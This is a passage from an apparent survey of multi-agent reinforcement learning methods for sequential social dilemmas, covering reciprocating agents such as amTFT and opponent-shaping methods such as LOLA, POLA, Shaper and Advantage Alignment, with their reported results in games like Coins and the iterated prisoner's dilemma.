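- Cooperative policies must be interchangeable, so that any of one player's works with any of the other's, and every such pairing must divide the total in the same way.

Garrido-Merchán points out that a player facing tit-for-tat only has to keep track of its own last move. The partner of an amTFT agent has a harder problem, because the agent's response depends on a running total and a countdown that the partner cannot see.

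Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after a punishment regardless of what the partner did during it. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare this to win-stay lose-shift. Returning to cooperation prevents long cycles of retaliation, but it also lets a permanent defector exploit the agent again after each punishment. They suggest raising $\alpha$ with each punishment to limit the damage.

The debit also does not count the preparation for a defection. The simulations assume that the partner goes back to cooperating after one unexpected move, so a step towards a coin of the wrong colour brings the partner no gain and adds nothing to the debit. The debit grows only when the partner takes the coin. This delay does little harm in Coins. In Gathering, however, two hits from the beam remove a player. Under the same rule, the first hit would add nothing to the debit, and the second would remove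 the agent before it could respond.

### Results in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich compare strategies on three measures:

- *Self-match* is what a player earns when its partner uses the same strategy.
- *Safety* is what the strategy earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. A large negative number means that defectors can exploit it.
- *Incentive to cooperate* is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy, minus what it earns by always defecting.

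| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two amTFT agents earned 93 per cent of what two unconditional cooperators earned. A defector earned 109 against an unconditional cooperator but only 32 against amTFT, while a partner who always cooperated with amTFT earned 65.

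Grim trigger, which Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted from Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, performed almost exactly like constant defection. It switched permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner made a move that grim trigger's own cooperative policy would not have made. A player can reach a coin by going up and then right, or right and then up, and two separately trained cooperators will not always choose the same route, so grim trigger treated harmless differences as defection. Under amTFT, by contrast, moves that lead to equally good outcomes have a debit of zero on average.

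The comparison changes two things at once, because grim trigger detects defection from actions and also never forgives. A grim trigger that used debits might have done better. Adding forgiveness to the action-based rule would probably not have been enough to make it work, since harmless differences in actions would keep triggering new punishments.

In a further experiment, a new agent learned from scratch against a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. When the partner played amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, but the learning algorithm was unstable under the discounting they needed.

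A low threshold makes an agent punish its partner for simulation errors, while a high one lets the partner get away with small defections. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes Coins partners with low thresholds (harsh reciprocators) and high thresholds (generous reciprocators).

Simulating the game after every unexpected move also takes a lot of computation. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced the simulations with a learned Q-function, but it needed extra training. Cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so their ordinary experience contains no examples of the actions the Q-function is most needed to assess.

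### When two cooperators disagree

Interchangeability is a reasonable assumption in Coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied games with several ways to cooperate. In the simplest, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both choose S, each earns 2. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. A designer who wants the highest total will train an agent to play B, and one who cares most about the worse-off player will train an agent to play S. When these two agents play each other, they choose differently and earn nothing, even though each is cooperative by its own standard.

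Retaliation can make matters worse when agents disagree about what counts as defection. Stastny and colleagues built a variant of Coins in which the players maximise their total reward by always collecting a shared coin together, although one of them benefits more from it. An agent trained for equality expects the disadvantaged player to take a private coin now and then, but an agent trained for the highest total would count this as defection and punish it. Versions of amTFT trained for different standards of welfare failed to cooperate with each other in such games.

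Stastny and colleagues address this problem with an agent that accepts more than one standard and looks for one that its partner also accepts. This increased cooperation significantly, but the underlying conflict remains, because an agent that accepts many standards lets its partner insist on the one the partner prefers.

### Judging by one's own rewards

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's actions. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer drop this requirement. Their example is Fishery, in which two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across. Fish start out young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish is worth 3, so a cooperator leaves the young fish for the other player.

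The agent again learns a cooperative and a selfish policy in advance, but it decides between them by looking at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while this average is above

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is a cooperator's average reward against a defector, and $\alpha$, now between 0 and 1, sets the agent's leniency. With the Coins results above and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold would be about 62 points per game. A partner who has defected can win back the agent's cooperation sooner by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

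This strategy has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent below the threshold, the partner gets no more than the average reward of mutual defection. A partner can still cheat somewhat without being punished by keeping the agent just above the threshold.

The proof requires that long-run average rewards not depend on where the game starts. The earlier game in which a lone defector permanently captures the advantage violates this condition. An agent there that waits for its rewards to fall would notice the defection only after the defector had secured that advantage. Interchangeability also remains an assumption.

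Judging by rewards can also take too long. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared this method with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the players do best by never scoring. In a risky version, the other player instead loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the expected loss is still 2.

| Game | Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
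|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Judging by rewards | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Judging by rewards | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The simpler method did at least as well as amTFT in the ordinary game and about as well in Coins on a larger board. In the risky game, a defector could score several times before a penalty affected the rewards of an agent using the simpler method. Over 1,000 steps, a partner earned more reward by defecting against this agent than by cooperating with it. amTFT could respond to the defection before any penalty occurred because its simulations use expected rewards.

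### Recognising and learning degrees of cooperation

Both methods choose between full cooperation and full defection, whereas Wang and colleagues use their mixed policies to cover the degrees in between. They trained a recurrent neural network to estimate a co-player's degree of cooperation from a sequence of game states. The agent gradually moves its own degree of cooperation towards the estimate and adds a small bonus, so that two cautious agents can lead each other towards full cooperation.

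The network trained only on the two extremes, yet its estimates for the mixtures in between rose almost in line with the true degree. When two such agents met, they reached full cooperation even if both began by defecting. Against a co-player that alternated between the extremes, the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected.

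However, detection is slow. In Gathering, the network needed 50 states for each estimate, and each new estimate had a weight of only 2 per cent, so after a sudden change in the estimates the agent takes about 34 updates to move halfway to its new degree of cooperation. Wang and colleagues found that detection was less accurate when co-players changed policy quickly, and they offer no guarantee like the theorem for amTFT.

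Mixing policies can also fail. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a room where cooperating means walking to the left side and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that mixes the two may stay in the middle and earn nothing. Wang and colleagues checked that their mixtures behaved sensibly in both of their games, but any new game would need the same check.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* does without separate cooperative and selfish policies. It trains a selfish agent, the innovator, alongside an imitator that receives a penalty when the two differ in "niceness". The niceness of an action is the change it makes to the other player's expected return:

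$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the innovator's state and action, and $Q$ and $V$ predict the imitator's return. The imitator adds up these values over time, giving older actions less weight, and its penalty is the squared difference between its own total and the innovator's. Selfish behaviour by the innovator therefore leads the imitator to behave similarly, which gives the innovator a reason to be less selfish.

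In Coins, the network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking a coin of the wrong colour and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own. In an example from a test game, steps towards the wrong coin also had negative values. Because these predictions reflect how the innovator behaves, they can show a defection while it is still being prepared, unlike the debit in amTFT. This may also explain why the value for taking the wrong coin is so far from −2, since much of the loss is already expected by then.

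Imitators raised the total reward in Coins well above that of selfish pairs but did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. The paper gives no numerical comparison because it used a new implementation of the game. Its explanation for the gap is that a learning partner can more easily tell what its defection led to when amTFT switches between two clearly different policies than when an imitator adjusts gradually.

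The learned method has the advantage over amTFT when no simulator is available, or when cooperative policies are not interchangeable because the best joint plan gives players different roles, as in Clean Up. Groups of one innovator and four imitators did much better than selfish groups in Clean Up and Harvest. But both players need the same actions, observations and payoffs, because the imitator learns how the innovator's actions affect it and then applies the same network to its own actions.

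*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adapts the running total of amTFT for agents that learn during play. Each such agent keeps a balance of how much the co-player has helped or harmed it, minus what it has done in return. At each step it receives an extra reward equal to the balance multiplied by the effect of its own action on the co-player. If the co-player takes one of its coins, the balance is roughly −2. Taking a coin back has an effect of −2, so the agent receives an extra reward of about 4 and the balance returns to about zero. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions and rewards, and they report that agents with this extra reward can lead selfish learners to cooperate.

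### When help goes round in a circle

All these agents repay the player who helped or harmed them. They cannot do this if A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, call such games circular. In their test game, four players collect coins in separate rooms. Each coin has one player's colour. That player gains 2 when anyone collects it, and the collector loses 1 if the colour is not their own. In the circular version, every coin in a player's room has the colour of the next player in the circle.

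Their graph-based tit-for-tat represents who can help whom as a network and searches it for cycles along which help can flow. Each agent then adjusts what it gives to one player according to what it receives from another. In the table, average reward is the group's total per step, and all figures are multiplied by 100.

| Strategy | Average reward, pairs | Average reward, circle | Incentive to cooperate, circle |
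|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 | −15.5 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 | −18.0 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 65.3 | 18.8 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | 67.8 | −17.8 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat worked when players could help each other in pairs and failed in the circle. The graph-based version worked in both, but it depends on knowing how cooperative each player currently is. In a separate test, the agents had to infer this instead of being told by the experimenters. Average reward in the circle fell only to 57.9, but the incentive to cooperate dropped to −16.0. The agents were still cooperating, but they had become almost as easy to exploit as unconditional cooperators.

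The method also needs a separate policy for every combination of players an agent might help, so each agent may need up to 16 policies with four players and up to 1,024 with ten.

### Using one's own values to judge the other's

The 2018 version of amTFT needs the partner's rewards to calculate debits. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rewards with the agent's own Q-function, applied with the players' actions swapped. The agent also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action the agent might take. To cooperate, the agent maximises its own value plus a multiple of the value it would have in its partner's place, and to defect, it maximises its own value minus that multiple.

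In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with equal weights on both terms, if the agent expects the co-player to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating scores 4 and defecting scores 2, so it cooperates either way. With the minus sign, defecting always scores higher, and the agent tries to come out ahead of the co-player, which is more hostile than maximising its own reward.

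To choose between the two policies, the agent keeps a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. The total can't drop below zero, so good behaviour does not build up credit for later defections. When the total crosses a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps. Under amTFT, the length of the punishment depends instead on the co-player's gain. A fixed length is simpler, but the punishment isn't guaranteed to outweigh that gain.

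In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 per round, while the selfish PPO learner it played against earned 3.7. With switching, the agent and the PPO learner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6, even when both were learning from the start. Two PPO learners together earned 2.

The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up and the only game in the study with a changing environment. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14, a PPO learner and the switching agent 16, and a PPO learner and the agent that always cooperated 18. The ranges across the five runs overlap, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent fired its beam about twice as often as the agent that always cooperated, and its partner cleaned somewhat more, but the pair didn't earn a higher total. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation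 helps less when the main difficulty is coordinating the work.

Exchanging perspectives may also be less accurate in such a game, because the formula swaps the players' actions but leaves the state unchanged. The agent therefore estimates what the other player's action would be worth from the agent's own position on the grid. This problem does not arise in a matrix game, where players have no positions.

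## Does shaping another learner still work outside matrix games?

Most of the reciprocating agents described so far follow a designer's rule, such as defecting for a while once a debit grows too large. Foerster and colleagues proposed opponent shaping, which aims to produce reciprocity from self-interest instead. An agent using their method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), learns to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by steering what its co-player learns. Every part of LOLA's calculation is harder in a Markov game.

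### Looking one learning step ahead

A naive co-player with policy parameters $\theta_2$ changes them in the direction that raises its own value:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A naive agent in the other seat would maximise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, its value against the co-player's present policy. A LOLA agent maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its value after the co-player's next step. For a small step, this is approximately

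$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The agent can steer $\Delta\theta_2$ because it depends on $\theta_1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$, while treating $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ as fixed, gives the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

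The part before the plus sign is the naive update, and the rest is the shaping term. In the shaping term, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in the co-player's policy, and the mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how the agent's policy affects the co-player's incentive to make that change.

A small example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3, 1, 0 and 4) and average them over a long game. The co-player cooperates with probability $x$ whatever happened before. The agent cooperates with probability $q$ after the co-player cooperated and $p$ after it defected, so overall it cooperates in a share $p + (q-p)x$ of rounds. The average payoffs are

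$$V_1 = 1 + 3x - [\,p + (q-p)x\,], \qquad V_2 = 1 + 3\,[\,p + (q-p)x\,] - x.$$

Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1.

| Agent's parameter | Naive update | Shaping term | LOLA update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation, $q$ | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Cooperating after defection, $p$ | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

A naive agent lowers both probabilities, $q$ and $p$, and drifts towards constant defection. The LOLA agent raises $q$ and lowers $p$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. The co-player's gradient is $3(q-p) - 1$, so the co-player starts learning to cooperate once $q$ exceeds $p$ by more than 1/3.

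If the agent could not respond to the co-player, $q$ and $p$ would be a single parameter. The two shaping terms would then cancel, and LOLA would learn exactly as a naive learner does. Shaping therefore works in this game only if the agent's policy can already respond to the co-player.

### From a matrix inverse to samples

In the repeated game, Foerster and colleagues can compute every quantity in the update exactly. Two memory-one policies determine a 4-by-4 matrix $P$ of probabilities of moving from one joint action to the next. From mutual cooperation, for example, the chance of staying there is the product of the two players' probabilities of cooperating. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the first joint action and $r_1$ the list of player 1's four payoffs. Summing the discounted payoffs over all rounds gives

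$$V_1 = p_0^{T}\left(I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots\right) r_1 = p_0^{T}\,(I - \gamma P)^{-1}\, r_1.$$

For two unconditional cooperators, this reduces to $3/(1-\gamma)$. The formula is a smooth function of the ten probabilities, so software can differentiate it as often as needed.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Over 50 training runs, two naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA pairs had learned tit-for-tat. The table shows what a learner earned in a further comparison, depending on its own method and its co-player's. Second-order LOLA assumes that the co-player is itself a LOLA agent.

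| Own method | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

LOLA earned more than naive learning against every kind of co-player, so a self-interested player has reason to adopt it. Second-order LOLA, which looks further ahead, had no advantage. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA earned against another LOLA player.

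No such formula is available in Coin Game, where players move around a board and harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. A 3-by-3 board with two players and one coin already has up to 1,458 arrangements. The players are also recurrent neural networks, whose behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent then has to estimate the mixed derivative from sampled episodes:

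$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{2,t}\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_{1,l})\right)\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_2(a_{2,l})\right)^{T}\right].$$

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because it multiplies each reward by two sums that both fluctuate more as the episode goes on. If each step adds independent noise of size 1 to each sum, then after 50 steps each sum is typically off by about 7 and their product by about 50. An ordinary policy gradient contains only one of the sums, so by this rough calculation the shaping term needs about 50 times as many episodes to reach the same absolute accuracy.

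Even in the repeated game, replacing exact gradients with sampled ones lowered the average reward of two LOLA agents from −1.06 to −1.17 and nearly doubled its spread across runs. In Coin Game, which Foerster and colleagues trained with batches of 4,000, naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

The formula also contains the co-player's parameters, rewards and learning rate, none of which a player would normally know. Foerster and colleagues removed the need to know the parameters by fitting a model of the co-player to its observed actions. With this change, LOLA agents took their own coins only about 60 per cent of the time. Very different network weights can produce the same behaviour, so a player cannot tell which weights its co-player has by watching it. The model therefore adds noise and bias to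 the estimated learning step.

### The same policy with different parameters

A model that predicts the co-player's actions is not enough for LOLA, because gradient steps also depend on how the parameters describe the policy. Suppose a player cooperates with a probability that depends on a number $\theta$, but the program stores $\varphi = \theta/2$ instead. The gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is twice as large, and each unit of $\varphi$ moves $\theta$ by two, so the same learning rate changes $\theta$ four times as much. A smaller learning rate would correct this, but it would not help if one parameter affected the player's behaviour in several states at once, because the update would then point in a different direction.

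Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that how a policy is parameterized can decide whether LOLA cooperates at all. They compared three parameterizations of a memory-one policy in a rescaled version of Foerster and colleagues' game: a table with a separate parameter for each state, a neural network, and a transformed table in which raising the parameter for "I cooperated and the other player defected" also lowers cooperation in every other state. The transformed table can still represent every policy the original table can. The entries below are average probabilities of cooperating after training, with the player's own action first in each state.

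| Method | Policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA | Transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA | Table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| POLA | Transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

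LOLA learned tit-for-tat perfectly with a plain table, but with the transformed table it learned nearly the reverse, cooperating only after being exploited.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, proximal LOLA or POLA, limits how far the agent's behaviour changes in one update instead of how far its parameters move. The new parameters are

$$\theta_1' = \arg\max_{\tilde\theta_1}\left[\,V_1\big(\tilde\theta_1,\, \theta_2'(\tilde\theta_1)\big) - \beta\, D\big(\pi_{\theta_1}\,\|\,\pi_{\tilde\theta_1}\big)\right].$$

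Here $D$ measures the difference between the old and new action probabilities, and $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty. The co-player's anticipated response, $\theta_2'(\tilde\theta_1)$, comes from a similar calculation with its own penalty. Two sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour therefore lead to the same new behaviour, if each maximisation has a single solution.

Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical. In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues approximated each update with 200 gradient steps. Each step needed newly simulated games, and they assumed that the agent knew the rules well enough to simulate them. One training run in Coin Game took about a day on a GPU.

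In the experiments, POLA and LOLA agents used recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, but they defected against a co-player that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect every time. In Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the highest cooperative reward, whereas LOLA agents soon learned to defect. Modelling the co-player reduced POLA's success only slightly, as expected, because POLA depends much more on the co-player's behaviour than on its weights.

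These Coin Game results appear to contradict the 80 per cent that Foerster and colleagues reported for LOLA. Zhao and colleagues say the original results cannot be reproduced because the software had bugs, such as always giving a coin to the red player when both players reached it together. They also changed the network and episode length. LOLA's success is therefore much better established in the repeated game than in Coin Game.

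### Treating the co-player's learning as part of the game

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) also lets an agent learn to shape a co-player, without calculating any derivative of the co-player's learning step. It treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is an entire episode and the co-player updates its policy between moves. An action that lowers the agent's reward now may then raise it several episodes later, and the agent can discover this by ordinary trial and error. LOLA, by contrast, accounts for only the next learning step.

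Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, describe M-FOS as using two networks, one that plays the game and one that adjusts the player between episodes. Their own method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network:

1. Clear the agent's memory and create a new naive co-player.
2. Play an episode.
3. Let the co-player update its policy, but keep the agent's memory.
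4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trial ends, adding up the agent's rewards.
5. Adjust the agent's network to increase this total, and start a new trial.

The agent's weights stay fixed during a trial, so it can adapt only through its memory. Khan and colleagues distinguish *history*, the memory of the current episode, from *context*, the memory of earlier ones. The agent can use history to respond to what the co-player has just done, and context to notice how the co-player is changing.

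They tested context in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by making the co-player stop learning after two episodes. An agent should then stop trying to shape the co-player's learning and play its best reply. Shaper earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 when its memory was wiped between episodes. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, wiping the memory eliminated Shaper's advantage when episodes lasted two rounds but not when they lasted 100. Apparently, an agent can learn enough about the co-player during a long episode that it doesn't need to remember earlier ones.

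Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that scored well. This method doesn't need access to the co-player's parameters, but it does need many co-players to practise against, and the agent may do worse against one that learns differently from those.

### A prisoner's dilemma on a grid

The most convincing success in a larger game comes from "IPD in the Matrix", a grid game based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Two players with a limited view walk around the grid and collect Cooperate and Defect coins. Once both have at least one coin, either can fire a beam at the other, and both then receive a prisoner's dilemma payoff. A player's chance of cooperating is the share of its coins that are Cooperate coins, so a player with one Cooperate and three Defect coins has a 25 per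 cent chance.

The table gives the agent's reward and then its naive co-player's. Rewards in the repeated game are per round, and all others are per episode. The Good Shepherd is an earlier shaping method whose agent has no memory of its own.

| Agent | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
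| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper and its co-player earned 22.4 and 21.5, about four times as much as two naive learners, who earned 5.6 each. The training method mattered a lot. When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO instead of evolution strategies, it earned only 7.4 and its co-player 7.3.

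Shaper achieved this by limiting which coins its co-player could collect, not by retaliating. In roughly the first 20 episodes, it picked up almost all the coins, especially Defect coins, so mostly Cooperate coins were left for the co-player. The co-player earned some reward from these and learned to collect more of them. Eventually, about 40 per cent of Shaper's coins and 60 per cent of the co-player's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10 per cent for naive learners. A player in a matrix game cannot take away an inexperienced co-player's option to defect. So although changing states make the shaping term harder to calculate, they can also give an agent new ways to influence what others learn.

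The comparison with the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, suggests that memory mattered less here than in the smaller games. The Good Shepherd and its co-player earned a total of 40.5, not far below the 43.9 that Shaper and its co-player earned. With the Good Shepherd, however, more of the total went to the co-player.

IPD in the Matrix also remains close to a matrix game. Its coins are labelled "cooperate" or "defect", and a two-by-two table sets the rewards for every encounter. In Clean Up or Harvest, an agent would have to shape behaviour that has no such labels and whose effects appear much later.

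### Why Coin Game is a weak test

Coin Game is the usual next step after the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Khan and colleagues found that agents can do well in it without memory. In their experiments, the memoryless Good Shepherd did at least as well as Shaper, earning 5.44 against Shaper's 4.63. This is possible because the current position often reveals what happened earlier. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, the players almost certainly went for the same coin, which then reappeared beneath them. One of them must therefore have gone for a coin of the wrong colour, and an agent can respond to that without remembering earlier moves.

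This seems to conflict with Lerer and Peysakhovich's view that agents who see only the current screen cannot maintain cooperation in Coin Game. However, a collected coin reappears at once in Khan and colleagues' game, while in the original a new one appears only now and then, so the original board probably shows less about recent moves. The Good Shepherd was also exploiting a beginner, which may require less information than maintaining cooperation with an equal.

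The other problem is the gap in skill. By the end of its training, a shaping agent has played for a long time, but each new co-player starts untrained. The agent can reach every coin first, which leaves the beginner with no rewards to learn from, and the agent's high score then looks like successful shaping. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that new co-players can learn at all against an experienced naive learner. In Coin Game, giving each player a view centred on itself helped beginners learn. The problem is smaller for LOLA and POLA, whose experiments start both players from scratch.

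### Rewarding a co-player that has been good to the agent

Advantage Alignment replaces LOLA's mixed derivative with a product of two quantities that reinforcement learners often estimate anyway. An *advantage* is the difference between the Q-value of what the players just did and the average value of the state, so it is positive when a step turned out better than usual. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that the co-player tends to choose actions with higher Q-values, and that the agent can influence these Q-values through its own policy. The agent then uses an ordinary policy gradient with its advantage $A_1(t)$ replaced by

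$$A_1^*(t) = A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_1(k)\right)A_2(t).$$

The sum in brackets shows whether the agent has recently done better or worse than expected. $A_2(t)$ is the co-player's advantage from the current step, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the co-player responds to differences in Q-values.

Suppose the agent leaves a coin for its co-player. The agent's advantage is −1, the co-player's is +2, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the sum in brackets is +2, the adjusted advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, and the agent becomes more likely to leave such coins. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and the agent becomes less likely to leave them. The formula produces reciprocity without labelling any action as cooperation. As with the earlier measure of niceness, a single step towards a coin can count as helpful or harmful.

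Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update also contains products of the two players' advantages, under a technical condition on how the parameters describe the co-player's policy. They also prove that this extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. But constant defection by both players is one such equilibrium, so the extra term cannot move agents away from it.

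In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In Coin Game they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors did not exploit them. Duque and colleagues report better results than any earlier method in Commons Harvest, which has more players, each of whom sees only part of the map. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which sums the last term over all of the agent's co-players.

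The method avoids LOLA's simulated learning steps, but the agent still has to estimate its co-player's advantages, which requires the co-player's rewards. The sum in brackets also does not distinguish a co-player's generosity from good luck. An unexpectedly good round in the repeated game usually means that the co-player cooperated, but in Harvest it may only mean that several apples grew back nearby.

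### Crediting an action with what the co-player learns from it

Trial-and-error methods such as M-FOS have to decide how much of a later reward to attribute to an earlier action. This is difficult because learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and update from all of them together. A single action then has only a small influence on the co-player's update, but the update affects every game that follows. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived the correct weights. For an action in game $b$ of a batch of $B$ games, the credit is

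$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\text{reward in the rest of this episode of game } b\Big) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\Big(\text{reward in all later episodes of game } b'\Big).$$

In an invented example with 16 parallel games, defecting in one game earns the agent 1 extra point now. It also slightly shifts the co-player's next update, which later lowers the agent's score by 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The total effect is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, so the agent should not defect. A method that counted only the game where the defection happened would calculate $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and encourage it. Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS similarly gives too much weight to the current episode, so its updates are biased and it can miss the benefits of shaping.

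The problem can occur even in a game with one state, but long episodes probably make it worse, since there are more actions to credit and more steps between an action and its effect on the co-player. Meulemans and colleagues report that their method learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a sequential dilemma adapted from the Melting Pot collection. In the sequential dilemma, they report that it did much better than earlier methods that use no model of the co-player.

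They also explain why self-interested shapers come to cooperate. Against a naive learner, the most profitable strategy is extortion, which teaches the co-player to cooperate but leaves the shaper most of the benefit. When two shapers try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation. Training should therefore include both naive learners, from which agents learn to extort, and other shapers.

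### Learning within an episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced the same effect without designated naive learners or a special gradient. Their agents use a sequence model, a network that bases each action on everything that has happened in the episode. Half of an agent's opponents were other learning agents, and half were memory-one strategies with five randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agent which kind it was facing, so to do well it had to work this out during the 100 rounds and adjust.

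The agents learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting in two control experiments. In one, they trained only against another learning agent, and in the other, they received a description of each opponent at the start. Both changes remove the need to learn about the opponent during play.

Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and find the best reply within an episode. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. When two extortionists trained against each other, they shifted towards cooperation, both within single episodes and over the course of training. An agent that adapts within an episode can therefore replace the naive learner, because other agents can shape how it adapts.

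These experiments cover only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where researchers can easily make a varied set of opponents because any five probabilities define a strategy. In a grid world, agents with random network weights would mostly wander aimlessly. To repeat the experiments in Harvest, researchers would probably first have to train a varied population of competent co-players and decide what kinds of variety matter.

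### Learning the update rule itself

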